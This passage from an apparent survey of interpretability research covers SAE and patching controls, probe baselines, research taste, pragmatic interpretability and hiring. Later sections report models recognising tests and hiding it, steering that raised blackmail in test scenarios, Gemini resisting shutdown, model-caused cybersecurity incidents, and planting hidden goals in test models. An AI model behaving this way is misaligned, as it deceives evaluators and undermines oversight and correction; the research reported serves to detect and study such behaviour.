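In the residual stream, the first three patches have roughly the same effect, as they should if the direction carries the information. No direction there is disconnected from everything that follows, so the team counted a direction as disconnected if the three attention heads that matter most for this task don't read it. In the MLP, patching the direction found by DAS removes almost half of the preference, but patching the whole layer slightly strengthens the preference. Most of the DAS direction's effect also disappears when its disconnected part is removed, even though that part by definition can't affect anything by itself.

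The team tested every direction on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. The MLP direction still worked, so testing on held-out data didn't reveal the illusion. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect.

A similar problem arises with facts. In the larger GPT-2 XL, DAS found directions in the MLP layers that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, but the effect vanished when the team removed the disconnected part or patched the whole layer. The team also showed that a popular way of editing facts, by making a small change to one layer's weights, is approximately equivalent to intervening along a single direction. This would explain why other researchers had managed to edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them, and it makes a successful edit poor evidence of where a model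 stores a fact.

### Whether "illusion" is the right word

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the group that developed DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accepted that such directions are common but thought they revealed how a network spreads information across its neurons. They also challenged the evidence on several points.

One objection is that removing the disconnected part can make a valid direction look wrong. For example, a tiny network from the original paper turns a number n into three hidden values (n, 0, n) and outputs twice the middle value plus the last, which is n. The last value carries the signal, and patching it from a run with n = 5 into a run with n = 1 changes the output to 5, as it should. But the part of the direction (0, 0, 1) that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that gives only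 1.8.

The output of 1.8 depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues expect that rescaling it to length 1, as the patching rule requires, would make the result worse. Rescaling actually gives an output of 5, so the good direction passes the check. But so does the misleading direction, the diagonal between the first two values. Because the network has a single output, only one direction can affect it, and removing the disconnected part of any candidate leaves only that direction. The objection therefore holds for this tiny network, where the check is useless. It is weaker for GPT-2's MLP, which outputs 768 numbers and where the check gave very different results for good and bad directions.

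Wu and colleagues also object to the score. The MLP patch reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47% but made it choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, and they regard that low rate as a failure to find anything. They point out that an almost undecided model could lose half of its preference with no visible change in behaviour. But GPT-2 typically favours the right name here by about 33 to 1. A 47% reduction would bring that down to between 6 and 7 to 1, a substantial shift for one direction in one layer. Makelov and colleagues add that three such components together would reliably change the answer.

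Wu and colleagues make a stronger case about the experiment on facts. Each DAS direction in that experiment was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may only produce one particular answer. A direction that worked on facts it hadn't been trained on would be much more interesting.

The two groups get nearly the same numbers for the indirect object task. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS themselves, patches changed the answer as intended about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% of the time in the MLP. The groups disagree about what a working patch in the MLP would mean. Rotating the tiny network's hidden layer makes the misleading direction act as the good one, so there is no mathematical reason to call one more real than the other. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that in a real transformer the rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream.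 They also consider it implausible that nearly every MLP layer along the way contains a hidden copy of the feature that normally cancels itself out.

Their result with random weights seems the best argument for the word "illusion", because an MLP with random weights hasn't learned anything about names. Both groups could accept the claim that patching this direction changes the answer, but the stronger claim that the model uses this direction to track the order of the names needs the additional checks.

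### Models that have learned nothing

In a well-known brain-scanning study, researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon, and a standard analysis found what looked like a response in its brain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from that study. The equivalent control in interpretability is a model with random weights. If a method finds equally convincing features in a random model, its output can't be evidence of what a model learned in training.

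Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this control on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open research models, and trained SAEs on 100 million tokens at many layers of each. Besides the trained models, they used copies with every weight replaced by random numbers of similar size, copies with everything except the trained embeddings and unembeddings randomized, and the models as they were before training.

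They scored 100 features per SAE. For each feature, a language model read texts that activated it and wrote an explanation. The language model then saw texts with certain words marked and used the explanation to judge whether the marks were in the right places. In many settings, the features of random models scored about as well as those of trained ones, and in the 6.9-billion-parameter model the curves overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

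As a further control, the researchers fed a trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared. Those features scored close to chance, so the scoring procedure didn't give high scores to everything.

A random transformer scores well because it scrambles its input in a consistent way. The word "papers" always enters it as the same vector, so an SAE can learn an easily explained feature for it. If an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, it can be written as Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is a list of strengths that are mostly zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives (WD)z. This changes the directions but keeps the same few features active, so an SAE can still find them.

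One feature from a fully randomised model shows the limits of this. It was active on "Christian" both in "Christian leaders" and in the name of Hans Christian Andersen. The feature responded to the word regardless of its meaning, whereas separating the two meanings would be useful to a trained model.

Heap and colleagues found such differences when they measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. In trained models, this variety increased in later layers, and some features responded to many different words and still had accurate explanations. Features in random models mostly kept responding to only one or a few words. SAEs on trained models therefore seem to capture something learned in training, but the average score that researchers had been using to compare SAEs doesn't show it.

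Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE rather than the model. They built three kinds of SAE with either the feature directions or the activation patterns held to random values, and compared them with fully trained ones. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

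The random-model control tests whether a result depends on what the model learned, and the random-SAE control tests the same for the SAE. Without either control, a high interpretability score is little evidence for a paper's features, even if those features are real.

### Simple probes as competition

A tool can find real structure and still perform worse than a simpler method. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs for this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. Some classifiers received a model's ordinary activations, and others received the SAE features that differed most between the two classes. The main results come from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

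Kantamneni and colleagues designed their comparison to favor neither side. A researcher who tries 20 SAEs and reports the one with the best test score has used the test data to choose it, which inflates the score. They instead imagined a practitioner who picks the best of a set of methods for each task using validation data, and only then looks at the test score. They asked whether this practitioner did better when the set included SAE probes. The set already contained five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, each tuned over ten settings.

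With plenty of clean data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, where a short list of meaningful features might keep a classifier from learning the wrong thing. They tested the probes with as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels on up to half of the examples, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions.

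Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes, using one dataset and features gathered from every token of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token, so they tried Anthropic's approach on 60 of their datasets.

| SAE probe | Ordinary probe | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value of each feature over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
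| Better of these two | Better of last token and a learned average over all tokens | 8.7% |

Most of the apparent progress for SAEs in the middle row comes from giving only the SAE side access to the whole text. The Anthropic researchers had tried to make the comparison fair by also taking the highest value of each coordinate of the ordinary activations. This baseline performed poorly, as one would expect in a residual stream with no privileged basis. To see the problem, a researcher had to understand some linear algebra as well as the need for a baseline.

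The same thing happened with the team's own discoveries. One SAE feature led them to ungrammatical sentences that a standard dataset had labelled as correct. Three language models, voting by majority, judged about a quarter of the dataset's labels to be wrong. Another feature showed that the AI-written texts in a dataset more often ended with a full stop, which a classifier could exploit without learning anything else about AI writing. Both looked like successes for SAEs until the team found that logistic regression on ordinary activations led to the same conclusions. Their *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the final results as "substantially more negative" than those in a post they had published a few months earlier. On the mislabelled sentences, however, the single grammar feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

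### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith and colleagues chose a task with an obvious use, detecting prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks (text meant to get a model past its safety training), and the test set used jailbreaks the probes hadn't seen. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous request contained.

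Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used one SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 features, the probe did well on prompts like those it had trained on but clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap.

The team also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. This probe also did significantly worse on the new prompts, so the SAE must have been discarding relevant information. Because of these findings and similar results from other groups, the team gave research on improving SAEs a lower priority.

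The team points out that the comparison was biased against SAEs in one way. Through SAE features, the team had found spurious differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as how often they ended in a bracket, and had removed these before comparing the probes. Without the SAE, the ordinary probes might have learned to rely on brackets.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected in a public exchange with the team that the experiment didn't test the main claims about SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE, one that split activations into understandable features with nothing missing, might not produce classifiers that generalize better to new data. He also argued that a linear probe used only as a classifier is hardly interpretability, since nobody examines the direction it finds. In his view, if the probe beats SAEs, that should lower confidence in interpretability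 in general for this task, not just in SAEs.

The DeepMind side replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but such a large one suggests that either "harmful intent" isn't a concept the model uses or the SAE failed to find it. The probe scores can't distinguish between these explanations. Another commenter suggested a test that might help, which is to predict whether the model will refuse a request instead of whether people consider it harmful. An SAE that captured the model's own slightly different notion of harm should do better on this test.

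### Finding what nobody was looking for

Most of these negative results come from tasks in which the researcher names the concept in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend SAEs on this basis in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. For detecting a known concept, such as basketball players, a linear probe trained on labelled examples is hard to beat. An SAE only approximates the activations, so it loses some of their information. But a researcher who asks what makes people click on a headline has no concept to train a probe on, and can instead check which SAE features predict clicks. The same applies to asking what a model represents after it writes the first line of a poem.

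Smith and colleagues largely agree. They expect SAEs to remain useful for investigating mysterious failures, and they used SAEs to find the brackets in their own data. Errors also matter less in such investigations. A wrong feature label can ruin a paper if the label is the finding, but it only wastes some time if the researcher goes on to test the idea by other means.

Methods for discovery should also be compared with baselines, but there is less evidence on how they compare. One member of the DeepMind team said in the discussion with Marks that it was unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need neither access to a model's internals nor expensive training. Marks mentioned an exercise in which teams had to find a model's hidden objective, and said that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs. A fair test would give two groups of researchers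 the same puzzle and amount of time, provide one group with an SAE and the other with a chatbot and a search tool, and count the correct explanations each group found.

Marks sees more value in a third use, removing a known but unwanted influence when no data isolate it. Marks and colleagues used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions, using only data in which gender and profession were perfectly correlated. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than it seemed, but still thinks the approach could help where no such shortcut exists.

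### When several explanations fit

Two different explanations can both pass every control so far. Suppose a network outputs whether exactly one of two switches, A and B, is on. It could check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on. It could also detect "A without B" and "B without A" separately. Both procedures give the same answer for all four settings of the switches, so a researcher has to look inside the network to decide between them.

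Looking inside a network may not show which explanation is right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues studied networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several algorithms that matched the same network under intervention. A language model is far larger, so it has more components and more possible circuits. Researchers who study language models can't list all the candidates, and usually stop when they find one that works.

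*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a related problem with SAEs. A feature that appears in only one of several training runs may still be useful, but it is hard to defend as one of the model's basic units.

A rival explanation matters only if it predicts a different result for some experiment. Two descriptions that differ only in their choice of axes, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, predict the same result for every experiment. If the network with the switches has a part that detects "both on", disabling it should make the network wrongly answer yes when both are on. A network that used the other procedure would have no such part. A researcher who can't think of an experiment like this should claim only to have found an explanation that fits, and say which tests it passed.

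### Which control each claim needs

| Claim | Control | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| "This feature stands for X" | Texts from several sources, translations and near misses; the same labelling procedure on random directions | The pattern changes with the source, or random directions look just as meaningful |
| "Most of these features are interpretable" | Weight each feature by how often it is active | The score drops sharply |
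| "The model learned these features" | The same method on a model with random weights | The random model's features are equally good and equally complex |
| "Training the SAE found these features" | An SAE with random directions or activation patterns | It scores about as well |
| "The model uses this direction" | Patch the whole activation; remove the disconnected part; repeat with random weights in that layer | The effect disappears in the first two checks or survives the third |
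| "The model stores this fact here" | Make the same edit in layers that shouldn't store it | The edit works there too |
| "This tool is better at detecting X" | A well-tuned simple probe with access to the same text, with methods chosen on validation data | The simple probe does as well |
| "This tool discovers things" | Other ways of generating ideas, given the same time; a separate test of each idea | The other methods find as much, or the ideas fail |
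| "This is how the model does it" | A deliberate search for a rival, and an experiment on which the two disagree | The rival passes the same tests |

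## Research taste: choosing what to work on

A result can pass every control in that table and still be useless because nobody needed to know it. Research taste is the trained judgement researchers use to choose promising problems, experiments and explanations. It determines which results they look for.

Nanda divides taste into intuition, a conceptual framework and a view of the whole field. Intuition is the quick sense that a plot is odd or a project is dull. The conceptual framework is the explicit knowledge of models and methods that lets a researcher explain such a reaction. The view of the field covers what other people have tried, which questions are still open and which answers would matter. Suppose a student proposes an SAE that reconstructs GPT-2 Small's activations 5% more accurately. An experienced researcher may lose interest within seconds, and can then explain that nobody knows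 what the extra accuracy would make possible and that several groups have already published similar improvements.

People easily mistake confidence for taste because both produce firm opinions about what to do next, and Nanda warns that novices often acquire confidence first. Researchers need some confidence to get through the weeks in which nothing works, but a novice can feel just as sure about a bad project. Keeping a written record of predictions helps researchers tell the two apart. If a researcher's favourite projects succeed no more often than the ones they turned down and other people pursued, their opinions reflected confidence rather than taste.

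### Why taste is slow to learn

Nanda ranks research skills by how soon a learner finds out whether they did well. Someone who writes or debugs an experiment knows within minutes or hours. Decisions about which experiments to prioritise, or when to abandon a direction, take weeks to assess, and it may take months to learn whether a research idea was good.

The wait for a project's outcome matters more because the outcome is weak evidence of whether the idea was good. A good idea can fail because of a bug, and a dull one can succeed because it's in fashion. Suppose 40% of projects succeed when a researcher chooses them one way and 20% when they're chosen another way. Detecting that difference reliably with an ordinary significance test would take about 80 projects of each kind, or 40 years in total at four projects a year. A similar comparison between two debugging habits would take two months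 at 20 bugs a week.

Researchers can't learn taste just by counting successes. They have to learn more from each project, which is one reason Nanda recommends working in sprints of one or two weeks with a post-mortem after each. He also tells beginners to extend a published paper instead of worrying about having good ideas yet.

Two exercises help learners draw on other people's experience. In the first, the learner writes down how they expect a mentor to answer a question, such as which of four projects to drop, and then asks it. Whenever the prediction is wrong, the two discuss why. An hour of this can produce a dozen corrections. In the second, the learner reads how a paper sets up its question and predicts the results before reading on. For example, someone who expected SAE features from random models to score near chance would learn something from Heap and colleagues about both SAEs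 and the scoring method. Learners get less from papers than from a mentor because failed projects are rarely published.

Both exercises train people to agree with established researchers, who can all make the same mistake. In early 2024, a trainee who could predict every answer from DeepMind's interpretability mentors would probably have learned to value lower SAE reconstruction error. Those mentors now think reconstruction error was a poor measure of progress.

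### Past and fading fashions

Nanda counts three once-popular lines of work as past or fading fashions. He helped start one of them, reverse engineering toy models trained on simple algorithms, by working out how a small transformer added numbers modulo 113. He now thinks researchers have learned the main lesson of this work, which is that people can sometimes explain such a network. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and his team add that toy models and tiny language models are so unlike frontier models that a researcher can easily end up studying quirks. They still see room for great projects on small models, but want a stronger justification for them.

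The second is finding circuits among attention heads, as in the indirect object study, for the reasons given earlier. Nanda criticizes incremental SAE work for trying to improve a score without a purpose. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he writes that his team spent the first half of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstructed activations and learned little about whether SAEs were useful. The team learned much more once it used them for tasks such as detecting harmful requests.

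There is a reasonable case for each of these. Researchers can check a claim about a tiny model far more completely than one about a large model, as Turner and colleagues did by listing every virtual weight in theirs. The old circuits now serve as test cases for AI agents, as in Haklay and colleagues' experiments. Nanda's team itself is still keen on SAE research with a definite task, such as finding evidence that a model is scheming. Calling a topic a fashion mainly means that too many people are working on it, which matters less to a student who needs practice than to someone planning a paper.

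### DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability

By December 2025 the DeepMind team had drawn a general lesson from its SAE work. It advises researchers to choose a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help make advanced AI safe, and then a proxy task that they can measure today and that tracks progress towards that goal. If the North Star is to stop future models from behaving differently in tests, a proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. Researchers should ask whether success on the proxy would make them think the North Star was closer. Reconstruction error fails this test because, although an error of zero would be wonderful, the team had no idea how useful a lower but nonzero error was.

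Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could get a top score on a benchmark and still miss every model that lies carefully. The team therefore wants researchers to keep looking for ways to succeed at the proxy without achieving the goal, and to change the proxy when that happens.

It also recommends trying simple methods first, including ones that don't use a model's internals. Its reasons for giving up on full reverse engineering are partly technical. SAEs leave an error that shows no sign of going away. When a researcher disables one component, others may compensate, which makes the result hard to interpret. Much of the behaviour that matters now happens over long chains of reasoning and many tool calls, but most interpretability methods explain how a model produces a single token.

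### The study of evaluation awareness

Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one influence on the team. In it, subtracting a steering vector showed that the model's 0% misalignment score depended heavily on its ability to recognise tests. Nanda describes the vector as the difference in activations between a prompt like "you're in a test" and one like "you are talking to a real user". A single pair of prompts was enough to make the vector, and SAEs did no better despite years of work on them.

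The problem was well chosen. Researchers had seen hardly any behaviour of this kind before 2025, so an earlier study would have had little to examine. The obvious remedy, making tests more realistic, was also becoming difficult because the model could recognise text written by a language model, which ruled out most of the easy ways to produce tests. A beginner could have coded the method in an afternoon, but would probably not have thought to apply it to this problem.

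According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the work began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. When they did, it blackmailed people more often in the test scenarios. The team then found that some vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone, so not mentioning tests is poor evidence that a model no longer suspects one.

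A researcher who tries many vectors and keeps the one that produces the most blackmail may have found a vector for bad behaviour. DeepMind advises optimising only for suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, and treating the misalignment rate as the outcome. Even then, the vector might contain some concept related to misalignment, which would make the 8% rate an artefact, though the DeepMind team doubts that this happened. Researchers could check by subtracting the same vector in ordinary conversations, where there is no test to recognise, and seeing whether the model misbehaves there too.

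### How far to follow curiosity

DeepMind's advice allows for projects without a goal. The researcher starts in a setting where interesting things are likely to turn up, explores freely for a fixed period (the team aims for two weeks), and then looks for a proxy task that would show whether the discovery is real. Researchers who can't find such a task should move on, or extend the period at most once.

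Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin did such a project under the team's supervision. To find out what a language model learns when developers train it to reason, they compared the probabilities that the original and trained models gave to each token. The probabilities were mostly similar. They differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back to reconsider. When the researchers inserted "Wait" into the original model's output, it backtracked fairly well. Perhaps the original model could already backtrack, and training had only taught it when to do so. To test this, they let the original model write the answer and used the trained model only to signal when to backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance. The experiment depended on noticing the word "Wait", so nobody could have specified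 it at the outset.

Lindsey's team at Anthropic works with fewer restrictions. It follows its curiosity until it understands something, and uses objective tasks mostly as a check at the end. One MATS project that Lindsey supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and went on for a month or two without a clear goal. Then the researchers found that the main axis of variation in their data behaved like an "assistant vector". They could then test, for example, whether fixing this vector at a high value makes a model harder to jailbreak.

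The DeepMind team attributes this success to great research taste and early access to new frontier models. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed, since the first people to study a new model might discover a lot with only average taste. Most researchers don't have this access, and for them the two-week limit seems a sensible precaution. DeepMind suggests that anyone who has finished several rounds of exploration without confirming anything interesting should switch to projects with a fixed task for a while.

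### Anthropic's new priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team had long pursued ambitious reverse engineering, but over the previous year it had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that models' written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

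DeepMind advises starting with simple methods. Its shutdown study went quickly because Gemini wrote down why it was resisting. The advice is harder to apply to a model that does more of this reasoning silently, because investigators will have fewer ideas about which prompts to try and will need to examine its activations sooner.

Lindsey's other reasons concern misbehaviour. After the cybersecurity incidents described earlier, Anthropic needed people who could work out why a model had acted as it did and explain it publicly. It also wants to predict how training will shape a model's alignment. The team's new directions are monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, and basic research on how models think and generalise.

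Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is going better. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders on the incidents. In each one, a language model describes an activation, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained the pair to make the rebuilt activation as accurate as possible. This training doesn't directly reward a description for being true or readable, so they had to test for both.

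They gave the tool to AI agents that were investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The agents beat the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. Working without the data matters because, in an earlier exercise with a hidden goal, the investigators had the training data, and some of their solutions amounted to an elaborate search through it. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

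The second change of direction isn't independent confirmation of the first, because Lindsey commented on a draft of DeepMind's post, and the post took its leading example from Lindsey's team.

### The case for ambitious reverse engineering

The equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers still pursue the older aim, according to *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a review of technical AI safety research.

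In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to DeepMind's overall approach to choosing problems. Ngo argued that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use. He said Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only ideas likely to pay off within ten years. One reply was that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps, and that methods such as monitoring a model's reasoning could prevent a catastrophe.

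DeepMind's team concedes that the largest discoveries may come from undirected work, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. But since researchers already tend to prefer curiosity-driven projects, the team thinks one more pragmatic researcher would add more to the field than one more curiosity-driven one. This seems a fair answer to Ngo only if enough people keep working on the long-term problems, and the team admits it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded.

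Other researchers reject the premise that networks are too tangled to understand. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread some of its founding evidence. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this as a sign of superposition and thought later neurons read the car feature back out. Cammarata now reports that nothing reads that combination of dog neurons, and knows of no other published circuit like it. If Cammarata is right, one misread example helped persuade researchers to spend years separating features with SAEs, although experiments on toy networks gave separate evidence that superposition can occur.

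Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. When Cammarata gave the network less capacity, its neurons covered broader categories instead of combining unrelated things, so that one neuron represented many kinds of car.

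Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation.) About 7% more have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many poles that seem to mix ideas turn out to extend a single one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on choices such as how many weak activations to count. But *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also found that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can predict when they are active.

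DeepMind thought networks have some clear structure and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Cammarata expects much less mess. A good way to compare the two views would be to replace every neuron's activation with the value its description predicts, then measure how well the model still performs. Even if people can describe each neuron, the neurons may combine in ways nobody can follow. DeepMind has said it would welcome any complex method that demonstrably works on an important task, so the ambitious researchers could also win the argument by showing that their methods do this.

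### What the new work requires

Researchers who move to pragmatic projects keep many of their old skills. DeepMind sees little difference between choosing a good comparison for activation patching and choosing a precise edit to a prompt, because both require thinking of everything else that might explain the result. But the newer work also requires methods that earlier interpretability researchers could mostly ignore.

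Researchers can use sampling to find out whether a sentence in a model's reasoning matters. They restart the reasoning, say, 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it, a technique that Google DeepMind has helped develop. If 40 of the first set and 75 of the second reach the right answer, the sentence probably mattered. A gap of five could easily be due to chance. This method requires some statistics and a budget for long runs, but no knowledge of activations.

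Researchers can build a test model by training it on invented documents that give it a hidden goal or make it behave differently when it is being tested. They then see whether colleagues who haven't been told about the trait can find it. The builder has to plant the trait without leaving obvious clues, and to consider whether it resembles one that would arise naturally. DeepMind prefers models with one specific trait to models that are supposed to represent a misaligned AI in general.

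Researchers who work on monitoring need to consider how much compute a method takes and how rare the harmful events are. A linear probe takes little compute because it reuses activations the model has already computed. Suppose one action in 100,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90% of the harmful actions but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In ten million actions, it flags 90 harmful ones and about 100,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one alert in 1,000 is real, even though the probe would look excellent in a paper. Google DeepMind therefore suggests using probes as a first layer, with slower methods that take more compute to examine what they flag.

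Incident investigators have a narrower task than researchers who hoped to prove a model safe. They need enough evidence to decide whether one harmful act was confusion or scheming. DeepMind thinks this suits interpretability, which it considers good at qualitative insights but weak at completeness and precision. Investigators still have to persuade people outside the field, such as managers who may have to decide whether to withdraw a model and need to know how strong the evidence is without reading the experiments. Anthropic had to correct its first account of the cybersecurity incidents. Someone writing an incident report has to tell readers who have never heard of a natural language autoencoder how far to trust one.

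## What employers ask for

In its job posting for *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, as of January 2026, Anthropic looks for a strong research record in any scientific field and some work on interpretability. It also wants people who are comfortable with messy experiments, in a field that it expects won't have a textbook for years. Everyone on the team writes code, runs experiments and interprets the results, and applicants should enjoy writing up their findings, even null ones. Python is the only programming language the company requires. It refers applicants to the article "So You Want to Work in Mechanistic Interpretability?" for more on the skills it looks for.

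Anthropic advertises separately for the people who build the systems its interpretability scientists use, in *Research Engineer, Interpretability* (April 2026) and *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability* (August 2026). Google DeepMind recruits through a general safety posting, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), where language model interpretability is one of five hiring priorities. OpenAI's *Researcher, Interpretability* (2026) is for someone who can both develop and carry out a research plan.

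Two of the postings are from Goodfire, a start-up. The *Research Scientist* role covers general interpretability research, and the *Forward Deployed Research Scientist, Life Sciences* role involves working with customers in biology. The *Research Engineer* posting is from Transluce, a non-profit lab that trains AI assistants to predict a model's behaviour from its activations.

Anthropic and OpenAI present most of their criteria as signs of a good fit, so "required" in this table means only that an item is on an employer's main list.

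| Role and date | Required skills | Preferred skills | Stated background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, research scientist, January 2026 | Python; designing and interpreting messy experiments; explaining results | — | Research record in any field; some interpretability work; bachelor's degree or equivalent |
| Anthropic, research engineer, April 2026 | Excellent programming; productive in Python; setting priorities; learning unfamiliar subjects quickly | Distributed systems; GPU or TPU performance; transformers | 5–10+ years of building software; no research experience needed; bachelor's degree or equivalent |
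| Anthropic, infrastructure engineer, August 2026 | Excellent programming; secure and scalable systems; communication between teams | Cloud systems; security; large-scale storage; compute scheduling | Significant infrastructure experience; no research experience needed; bachelor's degree or equivalent |
| Google DeepMind, research engineer, July 2026 | Working with research teams | Safety research on frontier models; training large models | 3 years in software, machine-learning engineering or research; bachelor's degree or equivalent |
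| OpenAI, interpretability researcher, March 2026 | Python or similar; quantitative reasoning; having thought deeply about routes to safe AI | — | PhD or research experience; 2+ years of research engineering; experience in AI safety, interpretability or something close |
| Goodfire, research scientist, April 2026 | Python and PyTorch; deep familiarity with large models; writing | Interpretability or alignment; leading research; open-source work | PhD or equivalent experience in machine learning, computer science or a quantitative science; 2 years of relevant experience |
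| Goodfire, life sciences scientist, June 2026 | As above | Leading research for customers; interpretability or alignment | PhD, MD or equivalent experience in biology; strong machine learning; computational biology |
| Transluce, research engineer, June 2026 | Fine-tuning; designing architectures; creating evaluations; experimental design; strong programming | — | Senior level |

Only Anthropic's scientist role and OpenAI's researcher role include interpretability among their main requirements, and OpenAI accepts neighbouring fields instead. Goodfire, an interpretability company, treats familiarity with the field as a bonus. Anthropic does the same in *Research Manager, Interpretability*, a January 2026 call for expressions of interest, but asks for at least two to five years of experience managing technical teams.

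These postings go out of date quickly. OpenAI now lists a "Researcher, Alignment Interpretability" role in its alignment team. The UK AI Security Institute also has an interpretability team, but it wasn't hiring when Nanda listed employers in September 2025.

### The hiring manager's list

Nanda, who hires researchers at Google DeepMind, has described what he thinks interpretability hiring managers look for. Most of the qualities he lists are hard to find in the job postings.

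| What Nanda says managers look for | Nearest equivalent in the postings |
|---|---|
| Projects completed from start to finish | Anthropic's research record; Goodfire's and OpenAI's "PhD or" equivalent |
| Research taste | OpenAI's researcher steers research towards usefulness or long-term scalability |
| Experiment design | Transluce asks for it by name; Anthropic's scientists design robust experiments |
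| Understanding of the field's ideas and literature | Anthropic's "some work" on interpretability |
| Productivity and conscientiousness | Goodfire wants people who move quickly and take ownership |
| Engineering | All of them |
| Skepticism, especially about one's own results | Anthropic's scientists write up null results; its engineers question assumptions |

Google DeepMind's posting asks for engineering and some contact with research, but nothing else on Nanda's list. This is weak evidence that the company doesn't care about skepticism or taste. A recruiter can check a degree and three years of experience on a CV in seconds, but can't check skepticism that way, and hardly any applicant would admit to lacking it.

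Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Goodfire don't list linear algebra, which Nanda calls essential, and they don't list activation patching, TransformerLens or nnsight either. Employers may assume that anyone with a research record knows the mathematics. They can also expect a good programmer to learn a particular library in a few weeks, and large companies may have their own tools.

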